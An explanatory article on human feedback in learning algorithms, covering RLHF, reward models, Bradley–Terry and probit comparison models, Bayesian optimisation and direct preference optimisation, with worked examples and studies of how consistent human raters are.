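# Human feedback in learning and decision-making algorithms

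## How a person takes part in a learning loop

Human-in-the-loop learning is a family of methods in which an algorithm acts, collects a person's response, adjusts itself and acts again. Companies use these methods to train the language models behind chatbots by having people rate their answers. Chemists and engineers use them to look for better molecules, materials and processes, where an expert's judgement can reduce the number of expensive experiments. Several research communities developed this work and use different terms for it; in human-computer interaction, it is usually called interactive machine learning. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton, 2018) describes this as a collaboration in which a person gives iterative feedback to a learning algorithm through an interface. The algorithm changes in response to the person, and the person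 also changes in response to its output.

### One turn of the loop

The learner is the algorithm that chooses actions or questions and updates itself based on the answers. In each turn, it produces something, such as a reply to a user or a proposed experiment, and a person's response affects what it produces next. In EvoGraphDice, a program that Boukhelifa and colleagues built for exploring large datasets, the user rates scatterplots from one to five with a slider. The program works out which visual patterns the user prefers and includes more of them in the next generation of plots.

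Users give explicit feedback when they knowingly rate something for an algorithm, for example with a slider. Programs can also infer implicit feedback from what people do for their own purposes, such as dragging related documents together on a screen. Of the 19 systems in Boukhelifa and colleagues' review, eight relied on explicit feedback, seven on implicit feedback and four on both.

As a rough test, a person is part of a learning loop if a different answer from them would have changed what the learner did next. Labelling a fixed dataset does not meet this test. If a hospital pays radiologists to mark ten thousand scans and then trains a classifier on them, no radiologist's answer affects which scan comes next.

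A person can also take part by approving decisions. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an AI agent that screened oxidants, chemicals that drive a type of reaction, on a laboratory instrument. A researcher approved the campaign and its limits, and the agent then chose measurements within those limits. The approval allowed the agent to proceed but gave it no information about which oxidant works best.

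The boundary is less clear when people intervene partway. In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (Savage and del Rio Chanona, 2024), the algorithm offers an engineer several promising and clearly different experiments, with its predictions for each, and the engineer picks one to run. The algorithm learns from the measurement and does not model the engineer's preferences, but the engineer's choice determines which measurement it gets and so affects every later proposal. By the test above, this is a loop, even though the engineer never grades anything.

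### Preferences as the goal, advice as evidence

Suppose a chatbot is meant to give users the explanation they prefer. It offers a user two explanations of a tax rule, and the user picks the second. The user may have answered carelessly, but no instrument can show that they preferred the first. Now suppose a chemist guesses which of two reaction conditions will give the higher yield. Running both reactions would show whether the guess was right.

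A person's preferences can define success, or the person can offer evidence about something an experiment can measure. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) makes clear that the same kind of question can serve either purpose. Its method shows an expert two designs, asks which is better, and treats the answer as noisy evidence about a measurable objective. Preferential Bayesian optimisation, a related search method, asks the same kind of question but aims to maximise the person's hidden preference itself.

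A learner with access to measurements can check an expert's record and, if it is poor, rely on experiments alone. It can't do this when the objective is the user's own satisfaction. Preferences can also change, whereas a reaction's yield doesn't depend on the chemist's opinion of it. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) points out that people may change their objective partway through, although preferential methods assume a fixed one.

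A person can take part in an experiment without giving feedback. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) lists both user preference and task completion time as objectives that interface designers sometimes optimise, and completion time can be measured with a stopwatch, without asking users for their opinion.

Many projects combine the roles. An engineer can measure an alloy's strength and cost, but someone still has to decide how much extra cost a given gain in strength is worth. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) uses experiments to measure the outcomes and estimates the trade-off from a decision-maker's choices among them.

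Even in chatbot training, the person answering may not be the person whose preferences count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the paid raters, known as annotators. They may extend the designers' judgements to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or community standards, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. Their own choices settle the question only in the third role. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings, acknowledges that its annotators had the first role, stating that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The company selected annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, and an agreement rate below 75% counted against a candidate. An annotator in that project could give a wrong answer in a way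 that the chatbot user above could not, because the target was somebody else's preference.

A harder case is a chemist who calls a molecule "promising". The chemist may be predicting that the molecule will bind to its target, which a test can check. The chemist may also prefer to work on it because it looks easy to make. Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, recognise both possibilities, including a preference for easily made molecules that conflicts with the stated objective. Their learner fits a score to the expert's comparisons and adds it to the predicted experimental result when ranking candidates.

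They tested this with simulated raters, programs that answer in place of a person. On standard mathematical test problems, one rater favoured options close to the true optimum. Even when feedback arrived in only about one round in ten, it clearly improved the search with their main statistical model, though it made the search worse with an alternative model on one problem. Another rater favoured options some distance from the optimum, and the same mechanism pulled the search towards those options. The formula is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish knowledge from taste. A third set of tests, on drug-discovery data, used a model trained on the preferences of 35 real chemists as the rater, and those preferences may well reflect both knowledge and taste.

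The obvious remedy is to ask separately which molecule will bind more strongly and which one the person would rather make. The first answer is evidence to weigh against measurements, while the second belongs in the definition of success if the project's owners want it there. For language models, Coyne similarly recommends separate procedures for different aspects of an answer.

### Policy, reward and the three steps of RLHF

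A policy is the rule the learner uses to pick an action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. For a laboratory search, the situation is the record of past experiments and the action is the next experiment. The reward is a number that measures how good the result was. In the laboratory, an instrument can supply this number. But nobody can write a formula that scores a chatbot's explanation of a tax rule, so the learner has to estimate the reward from people's responses.

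A learner that knows little must balance exploitation, choosing what looks best on present evidence, against exploration, trying something uncertain in order to learn. Regret is the total value lost compared with always choosing the best option. If a reaction's best possible yield is 80% and three successive runs give 60%, 75% and 80%, the regret is 20 + 5 + 0 = 25 percentage points. Regret is a suitable measure when every action matters, as when each poor reply reaches a real user. It is less suitable for a laboratory, which may not mind a few bad runs if the last one finds an excellent catalyst.

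Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the main technique for training language models on people's judgements. It has three steps:

1. People compare or rank several outputs of the model. Where more than one person has judged the same output, the developers combine the judgements, for instance by majority vote.
2. The developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts the hidden score of any output. They usually assume that a larger gap in score makes a choice more predictable, an idea that the Bradley–Terry model states exactly.
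3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that it produces outputs with higher predicted scores.

In the third step, the reward model scores the outputs instead of a person. This makes large-scale training practical, but it also means that the policy is trained to maximise predicted approval, even where the predictions are wrong. If the procedure is run only once, it resembles training on a fixed dataset. It becomes a loop when the developers collect new comparisons of the updated policy's outputs and repeat the process. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

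### Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimisation

In laboratory searches, the bottleneck is the time and money each experiment takes. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical materials problem has 5 to 15 adjustable variables, and that each round of experiments takes days to weeks and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. The learner therefore has to extract a lot of information from a few dozen results.

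A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every possible experiment. It assumes that similar settings tend to give similar results. Formally, it treats the unknown values at any finite set of settings as jointly normally distributed, and a function called the kernel determines how strongly each pair of values is correlated.

An experiment changes the model's predictions much more at nearby settings than at distant ones. For example, temperature might be the only variable in a reaction, and a precise measurement at 80 °C might come out 10 points above the expected yield. If the kernel gives 85 °C a correlation of 0.8 with 80 °C, the model predicts 0.8 × 10 = 8 points above expectation at 85 °C, and the uncertainty there shrinks to √(1 − 0.8²), or 60% of its former size. At 120 °C, with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction rises by only 1 point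 and the uncertainty hardly changes.

Bayesian optimisation uses such a model to choose each next experiment. The learner starts from a few initial results, fits the model, scores the possible experiments with a formula, runs the one with the highest score, adds the result to its data and repeats. The formula is the acquisition rule (most papers say "acquisition function"). A widely used one is the upper-confidence rule:

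score = predicted value + β × uncertainty

The multiplier β sets the appetite for exploration. Yu and colleagues use β = 2 in their example code. Consider two candidate experiments, with yields and uncertainties in percentage points:

| Candidate | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score with β = 2 | Score with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 3 | 84 | 81 |
| B | 70 | 9 | 88 | 79 |

With β = 2, the learner runs B, although A has the better prediction, because B could plausibly turn out much better. With β = 1, it runs A. The choice changes at β = 8/6, or about 1.33, where the amount added for B's uncertainty offsets its lower prediction. If the learner runs B and gets 66%, B's uncertainty drops to perhaps one point and its score to about 68, so the learner runs A next, unless B's result has also lowered the prediction for A.

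In this procedure, an expert such as a chemist might suggest the initial experiments, choose from a shortlist or veto a proposal. If the chemist knows that the solvent in B decomposes at the planned temperature, vetoing B avoids a wasted run, but a mistaken veto loses whatever B would have revealed.

### Why laboratories removed people, and why some are returning

Automated science began by removing such interventions. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces AI systems directly controlling laboratory equipment back to 1990. Adam, a robot for yeast genetics described in 2009, formed hypotheses, tested them in experiments and revised its beliefs. Its successor, Eve, applied repeated cycles of prediction and testing to drug discovery. King credits Eve with the basic design of today's self-driving laboratories, in which software picks experiments and robots carry them out.

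Researchers reduced people's role in the loop to speed up experiments. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the gain to better planning, which reduces the number of experiments, and to less human labour in both running experiments and deciding on them. A robot that could work through the night loses hours if it has to wait until morning for a chemist's opinion. In what King calls closed-loop autonomy, humans still specify the objective, the available actions and the operating limits.

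One reason to give people a larger role in the loop again is that objectives proved difficult to specify. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* recalls the promise that Bayesian optimisation would "take the human out of the loop", and observes that decision-makers often struggle to describe what they want to optimise. Another reason is that experts know things that are hard to write into a model beforehand. Yu and colleagues add that a fully automatic search may propose experiments that a specialist finds implausible or does not trust. Savage and del Rio Chanona argue that having a human choose at each step improves accountability.

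In a recent catalyst search, scientists inspected a learned model and edited it by hand, using their intuition about the molecular fragments that cling to a catalyst's surface during the reaction. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that the team found a record-performing catalyst in 5 weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks of conventional work. Because the baseline is conventional experimentation, the comparison does not separate the value of the scientists' edits from the value of the automation around them.

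How much involvement is worth the person's time remains a practical question. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which describes a system for automating whole research projects, argues that full automation lowers quality where domain judgement matters, while requiring approval of every step cancels out the time saved. The system therefore offers several settings, including one that pauses at three fixed checkpoints and another that involves the researcher in six important decisions, such as forming the hypothesis. Kristiadi and colleagues instead let experts comment whenever they like while the experiments keep running.

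## Comparisons as noisy measurements of a hidden score

To find out what people think of a chatbot's replies, designers more often ask them to choose the better of two options than to give a mark out of ten. The learner treats each comparison as a noisy measurement of a hidden score, a number attached to each option that papers call the reward or the utility.

### Why designers ask for comparisons

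Marks depend on how each person uses the scale. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to mark works from 1 to 5. Individual specialists' average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme marks (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. An average of such marks reflects the markers' habits as well as the painting's quality. A strict and a lenient marker can still agree on which of two paintings is better. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) note in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that in some applications people cannot put a number on quality.

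One argument against comparisons is that a mark out of 100 carries more information than a choice between two options. Anyone can turn two marks into a comparison by checking which is higher. If people compared options by first marking each one in their heads, asking only for the comparison would throw information away.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 real participants, who at random either estimated numbers or compared items in pairs. Five of the tasks had correct answers. The researchers converted the numerical estimates into comparisons and counted the errors:

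| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors in converted estimates | Median time, comparing | Median time, estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of misspelled words | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

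People evidently do not compare two distances by estimating both and subtracting. Some of the time saved is due to the format, because each comparison covered two items.

Fewer errors per answer do not guarantee a better final estimate, because each comparison carries little information. When Shah and colleagues pooled the answers of five workers to reconstruct the original quantities, comparisons gave roughly half the squared error of direct estimates for city distances (0.168 against 0.330). For misspelled words, direct estimates were very slightly more accurate (0.350 against 0.358). *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later analysis, finds that the better format depends on the noise in each kind of answer and the range of the scores, regardless of the number of items or answers. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest trying both formats on a few items with known answers before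 choosing one.

Paintings have no known correct scores, so researchers can only check whether people agree. Zhao and colleagues had their specialists both mark paintings and compare them in pairs. The researchers then converted the marks into comparisons of the same pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted marks. However, the specialists always gave the marks first, so familiarity with the paintings may have helped them agree on the direct comparisons.

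The comparisons also took about 108 hours of expert time, while the marks took about 7. One specialist's comparisons took roughly seven hours and gave a ranking that correlated 0.860 with the whole panel's. Three specialists' marks took about an hour and a half in total and gave a correlation of 0.910. Zhao and colleagues checked each method against its own full-panel ranking, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that marks can be the better use of a fixed number of hours. Fewer comparisons might also have been enough, since with an AI model as a simulated rater, the ranking settled well before the 612 pairs per category that the specialists judged.

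A sorting procedure can reduce the number of comparisons by skipping pairs whose order follows from earlier answers. *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable* (Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues, 2024) used one to rank 50 CT scans with about 220 comparisons per person, instead of the 1,225 needed to cover every pair. Six observers, five radiologists and a trainee, agreed more closely when comparing scans than when scoring them from 1 to 5. On a scale where 1 is total agreement, agreement rose from 0.665 to 0.785 for scans that differed clearly in quality and from 0.276 to 0.562 for scans that differed only slightly, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Observers also judged some scans twice. Four were more consistent with themselves when comparing, one was about the same and one was less consistent. One observer gave nearly every scan a 4 when scoring,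 but ranked the scans by comparison in much the same order both times.

Smaller or less formal studies point the same way. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people rating image captions worked faster and agreed more when comparing. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), crowd workers judged ten paintings in several formats and then chose the resulting ranking that best reflected their taste. They chose the ranking built from comparisons 243 times and the one built from free-form numbers 98 times, though the comparisons required 45 answers and the numbers only ten.

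For chatbot replies, however, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that human annotators' ratings and comparisons of the same replies disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. This figure includes pairs where the annotator rated both replies equally but preferred one when comparing them, and the disagreements tended to involve replies of similar quality. But the annotators also seemed to apply different standards to the two tasks. For instance, they gave higher ratings to denser replies but favoured accuracy in comparisons. The comparisons were not very reliable either, as a fourth annotator matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time.

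The question format even affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained two reward models on feedback from an AI model, one on ratings and one on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several replies. When real people judged the results by comparing, the comparison-trained system beat the original model by 11.2 percentage points, and the rating-trained system beat it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the margins were 4 points for the comparison-trained system and 5 for the rating-trained one. If a person's preference defines success, the question format partly determines what counts as success.

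### The Bradley–Terry and probit models

Learning from comparisons requires a rule that connects hidden scores to answers. In the rule that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, each option has a true score, and a person perceives each score with a random error and picks the option whose perceived score is higher. The error allows for people giving different answers when they see the same pair again.

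Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show how the shape of the error determines the model. Suppose that two options have scores a and b, and that the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Write A for e^a and B for e^b. The chance that the second option's perceived value falls below some number x is then exp(−B·e^(−x)). The first option wins if the second falls below it, so its chance of winning is an average over every value x that the first option might take:

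P(first wins) = ∫ exp(−B·e^(−x)) × A·e^(−x)·exp(−A·e^(−x)) dx

The part after the multiplication sign is the probability density of the first option's perceived value. Merging the two exponentials gives A/(A + B) times another Gumbel density, which integrates to 1. What remains is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first wins) = A/(A + B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in scores. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for ranking chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

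If three options have hidden scores of 2, 1 and 0, their values of e^score are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The first option beats the second with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, and the third with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 1), or 88%. The second beats the third 73% of the time. Under this model odds multiply, a rule that real choices may not follow. The odds are 2.72 to 1 that the first option beats the second and 2.72 to 1 that the second beats the third, so they must be 7.39 to 1 that the first beats the third.

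Thurstone himself assumed normally distributed errors. If each error has standard deviation σ, their difference has standard deviation √2·σ, which leads to the probit model, also known as the Thurstone or Thurstone–Mosteller model:

P(first wins) = Φ((a − b)/(√2·σ))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If σ is set so that both models give 73.1% at a difference of 1, they compare as follows:

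| Difference in scores | Bradley–Terry | Probit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

Hamilton and colleagues report that fitted Bradley–Terry and probit models are usually very similar. They differ on rare upsets. At a score difference of 5, the weaker option wins about once in 150 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 1,000 under the probit model. Each model has a possible psychological explanation. The probit model's normal errors arise if a sensation averages many small stimuli, and Bradley–Terry's Gumbel errors can arise if it reflects the strongest of them. In practice, researchers often choose between the models for convenience, since the Bradley–Terry formula is simple to compute and normal errors combine easily with a Gaussian process.

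### Scores without a zero point

Adding 10 to every score in the example gives 12, 11 and 10. The differences stay the same, and so do the probabilities of 73%, 73% and 88%. No number of comparisons could distinguish the two sets of scores, because the answers depend only on differences. Statisticians therefore fix the scores by a convention. *Ludometrics* (2018), a study of luck in games, makes the scores sum to zero, which would turn the three scores into 1, 0 and −1.

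The unit of the scores is a convention too. In the probit model, doubling σ and every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The Bradley–Terry formula above fixes the amount of error, so a larger gap means more predictable choices. If one person picks tea over coffee 73% of the time and another does so 95% of the time, the fitted gaps are 1.0 and 2.9. The second person chooses more consistently, but this does not mean that tea gives them almost three times as much extra pleasure.

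Language models raise the same difficulty across prompts, because raters normally compare replies to the same prompt. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, point out that adding a constant to the scores of all replies to a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, even if the constant differs between prompts. If a reward model gives 5 to an explanation of a tax rule and 3 to a poem, the comparisons provide no evidence that the explanation was better. Developers can safely use the scores to choose between two explanations of the tax rule, but averaging scores by subject is a less reliable way to find where a chatbot performs badly.

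Two options generally share a scale only if a chain of comparisons links them. The specialists in Zhao and colleagues' study never compared a landscape with a figure painting, so the researchers had to return to the ratings. They chose paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on and used them as fixed points for the scores. Without these anchors, the results of two fitting methods differed by an average of 0.28 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.16 when the anchors were used.

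In a laboratory, direct measurements can anchor the hidden scores. Haltia and colleagues fit one unknown function to both comparisons and direct measurements. If the instrument reports yield in percentage points, the hidden scores are in percentage points too, and an expert's comparisons help fill in the values between measurements.

### Fitting a short list of scores

Maximum likelihood picks the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. If option A beats option B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted probability that A wins is 73/100, and the fitted gap between their scores is log(73/27), or about 1.

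With three options, a single set of scores has to account for all the pairs. Suppose that people make 100 comparisons of each pair. A beats B 73 times, B beats C 73 times and A beats C 80 times. The first two results imply that A should beat C about 88 times, so no set of scores fits perfectly. The computer looks for the scores that maximise

Σ log P(recorded winner beats recorded loser)

where the sum runs over all 300 answers. At the maximum, each option's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won: 153 for A, 100 for B and 47 for C. With C's score set to 0, the solution is about 1.63 for A and 0.82 for B. The fitted model then expects A to beat B 69 times and C 84 times, a compromise between the conflicting results.

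This sum has only one peak, so an algorithm that keeps moving uphill will find it. But the peak can lie at infinity. If A had won all its comparisons, for example, raising its score would always improve the fit. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite scores: for every division of the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that has beaten one in the other. When the data don't meet this condition, a penalty on extreme scores keeps the estimates finite.

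The learner could also skip hidden scores and record how often one option beats the other in each pair, an approach that Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe. With 50 options, this means estimating 1,225 probabilities instead of 49 score differences. Using hidden scores therefore requires much less data, provided that people's choices roughly follow the model.

### Fitting a reward model

A list of scores is useless for a chatbot, because almost every reply is new. The reward model in RLHF is therefore a neural network that can score any reply to a prompt. For each comparison, the training procedure computes

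loss = −log logistic(score of the preferred reply − score of the rejected reply)

where logistic(d) stands for 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This is the same maximum-likelihood calculation with the sign reversed, so minimising the loss maximises the likelihood.

Suppose the network scores two replies at 1.0 and 0.5, which gives the first a 62% chance of winning. If the rater prefers the first, the loss is 0.47, and training pushes the two scores apart in proportion to 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If the rater prefers the second, the loss is 0.97, and training pushes the scores the other way in proportion to 0.62, so a surprising answer has more influence. Because the network uses the same parameters to score every reply, each adjustment also changes the scores of other replies, including ones that nobody has rated. A tie has no winner to put into the formula, so Bansal and colleagues left ties out.

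A neural network lacks the single peak that makes a short list easy to fit, but some guarantees still hold. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on the error of a sufficiently wide network trained this way, with a penalty for moving far from its starting parameters. The limit applies to the difference between two options' scores, which is all that comparisons can determine.

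### Adding uncertainty with a Gaussian process

The reward model above gives each reply a single score, with no estimate of uncertainty. A Gaussian process fitted to comparisons also provides the uncertainty estimate that an acquisition rule needs. Chu and Ghahramani helped establish this approach in 2005, and *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) lists their work among the first studies of learning from preferences. Preferential Bayesian optimisation relies on Gaussian process models of this kind.

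The learner begins with a Gaussian process over the hidden scores and usually links the scores to the answers through the probit model. If it measured the scores directly, their updated distribution would still be normal. But a comparison only indicates which score is probably higher, and the exact updated distribution no longer has a convenient formula, so the learner approximates it with a normal distribution.

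Consider two designs about which the learner knows nothing. Each score has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they are uncorrelated, and σ is 1. An expert prefers the first design. By a formula in Haltia and colleagues' paper, the average score then shifts by

φ(τ)/Φ(τ) × covariance with the gap/ν

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve, ν² is the variance of the gap plus 2σ², and τ is the predicted gap divided by ν. Here ν is 2 and τ is 0, so the preferred design rises by 0.80 × 1/2 = 0.40 and the other falls by the same amount. A third design whose score has a correlation of 0.8 with the winner's and 0.1 with the loser's rises by 0.28, although the expert never saw it.

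The same model predicts probabilities closer to 50% when the scores are uncertain. If the predicted gap is 1 with no uncertainty, the model gives the better design a 76% chance of winning the next comparison. If the gap has a variance of 2, the chance drops to 69%.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, merges the reward-model and policy-training steps of RLHF into one. It relies on the way developers usually set up the policy's training. They maximise the average reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy, typically the language model as it was before preference training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For any reward r, the best policy is then

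π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x)

where π(y|x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x, π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Li and Yan credit this use of the formula to Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over every possible reply, which is impractical. But Z(x) is the same for both replies to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in their rewards, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives DPO's formula:

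loss = −log logistic(β·[log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))])

where y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. Minimising this loss adjusts the policy directly. The hidden score has not gone away: apart from a constant for each prompt, it is now β times the log of how much more likely the policy makes a reply than the reference policy did.

With β = 0.1, a hidden-score gap of 1 means that training has multiplied the odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one by e^10, or about 22,000. A reply's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so small changes compound over a long reply. If the preferred reply has 100 words, making each word about 10% more likely is enough to produce this increase.

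DPO simplifies training, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and can learn only from the comparisons in its dataset. Li and Yan note that its efficiency depends on how well this fixed dataset covers the possible replies.

### Near-certain answers and the size of a gap

If one option almost always wins, another win adds little information about how much better it is. The slope of the logistic curve measures how much information a comparison gives about the gap in scores. The slope is the rate at which the chance of winning, p, changes as the gap grows, and it equals p(1 − p). It falls from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.9933 × 0.0067, or about 0.007, at a gap of 5.

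Widening a score gap from 0 to 0.5 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 62%, which is often detectable with a hundred comparisons. Widening it from 5 to 5.5 raises the chance from 99.3% to 99.6%. The expected number of upsets in a hundred comparisons then falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and there will usually be none or one in either case.

The standard error of an estimated gap is about 1/√(n × slope) after n comparisons. Reducing it to 0.2 takes about 100 comparisons when the true gap is 0 and about 3,800 when it is 5. For the gap of 5, comparing each option with a third halfway between them would take about 1,400 comparisons in total, which is one reason the choice of pairs matters. Ben Yahmed and colleagues calculate that if scores range from −5 to 5, the reciprocal of the smallest slope exceeds 22,000. This constant, κ, appears in many theoretical limits on regret.

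The Gaussian process behaves similarly. Suppose the learner in the earlier example had already predicted a gap of 4 in favour of the first design, with the same uncertainty. If the expert then preferred that design, as expected, its score would rise by only 0.03, compared with 0.40 originally. The opposite answer would lower it by 1.19.

Estimates of large gaps also depend heavily on the assumed error distribution. If an option loses 1% of its comparisons, the estimated gap is 4.6 under the Bradley–Terry model and 3.8 under the probit model, scaled as in the table above. The difference hardly matters to a learner that only has to pick the better option. In RLHF, it matters a good deal if a change to the policy improves the replies to some prompts and worsens the replies to others, because the learner then has to weigh one gap against another.

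## When people do not choose as the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each option has a single score, that this score stays the same, that errors on different questions are independent, and that one set of scores describes everyone who answers. Real answers break all four assumptions to some degree, which statisticians call misspecification. Some mismatches only make the estimates less precise, while others make the learner confident in the wrong option.

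### A single score for each option

If each option has one score, a person who usually prefers A to B and B to C must usually prefer A to C. Preferences that form a cycle break this rule. Suppose that flat B is slightly larger and more expensive than A, and C is slightly larger and more expensive than B. Someone who ignores small differences in size will take A over B and B over C to save money. But the difference in size between A and C is too big to ignore, so they take C over A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview of preference learning, explains cycles as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons.

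In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight large datasets of real results. Seven came from games and sports, and one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two language models. They split each dataset in half, calculated extra information about the competitors from one half, and checked whether it improved the model's fit to the other. If Bradley–Terry were correct, the extra information would not improve the fit, because the scores would already contain everything relevant. The test rejected the model for all eight datasets.

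For Chatbot Arena, however, the first version of the test found no departure from the model. A version that could detect cycles rejected the model, and so did one that used each competitor's running rating at the time of the comparison. The dataset has about 1.5 million comparisons, enough to reveal a very small departure. A rating system that allows cycles also predicted the Arena results no better than a system with one score per chatbot.

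Scores can also depend on what else is on offer. Suppose shoppers split evenly between a cheap camera and an expensive one. Adding a third camera that costs as much as the expensive one but is plainly worse may make the expensive one look like good value. If scores were fixed, the third camera could not change the odds between the first two. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) cites laboratory experiments and real choice data in which such odds do change. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) extends the standard model so that the other options can raise or lower an option's score. Asking about only two options at a time removes the third camera, but the other option can still influence which attributes a person notices.

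### Stable scores and independent errors

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled. The 52 people analysed in the larger of two studies departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time on the three easy pairs and 12–14% of the time on the three contested ones. Only five of them never changed an answer. On contested pairs, unusual answers took longer on average than usual ones, so haste does not seem to explain the changes.

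The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will waver when two scores are close, so changed answers alone are not evidence against a stable score. Participants did waver more when their fitted scores for the two options were close.

As a stricter check, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, compared with 73% for models of different people. Agreement was only 89% even for a simulated rater that always followed one fixed rule, because each model had so few answers to learn from. The 9-point gap between real people and the simulated rater could reflect drift in what people cared about, or random errors, which the simulated rater never made. The experiment does not show how much of the gap is drift.

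Ratings of chatbot conversations can vary much more. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined scores from 0 to 100 given by human annotators in two public datasets. In one dataset, an annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, where annotators rated how harmful a request was, 16.7% of ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

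Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these answers express no preference and that people give them because the form requires an answer. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, which a model with random errors can represent. But such a model would also treat the ratings of "Hello" as noisy measurements of a preference that may not exist.

Taking a majority vote among raters tends to cancel out their independent errors but not the errors they share. If each of 101 raters independently errs on 30% of questions, the majority is almost never wrong. But if misleading wording causes them all to err on the same 30% of questions, the majority is wrong on those questions too, however many raters the developers hire.

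The harm ratings contain a possible example. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The scale may explain part of the gap in ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

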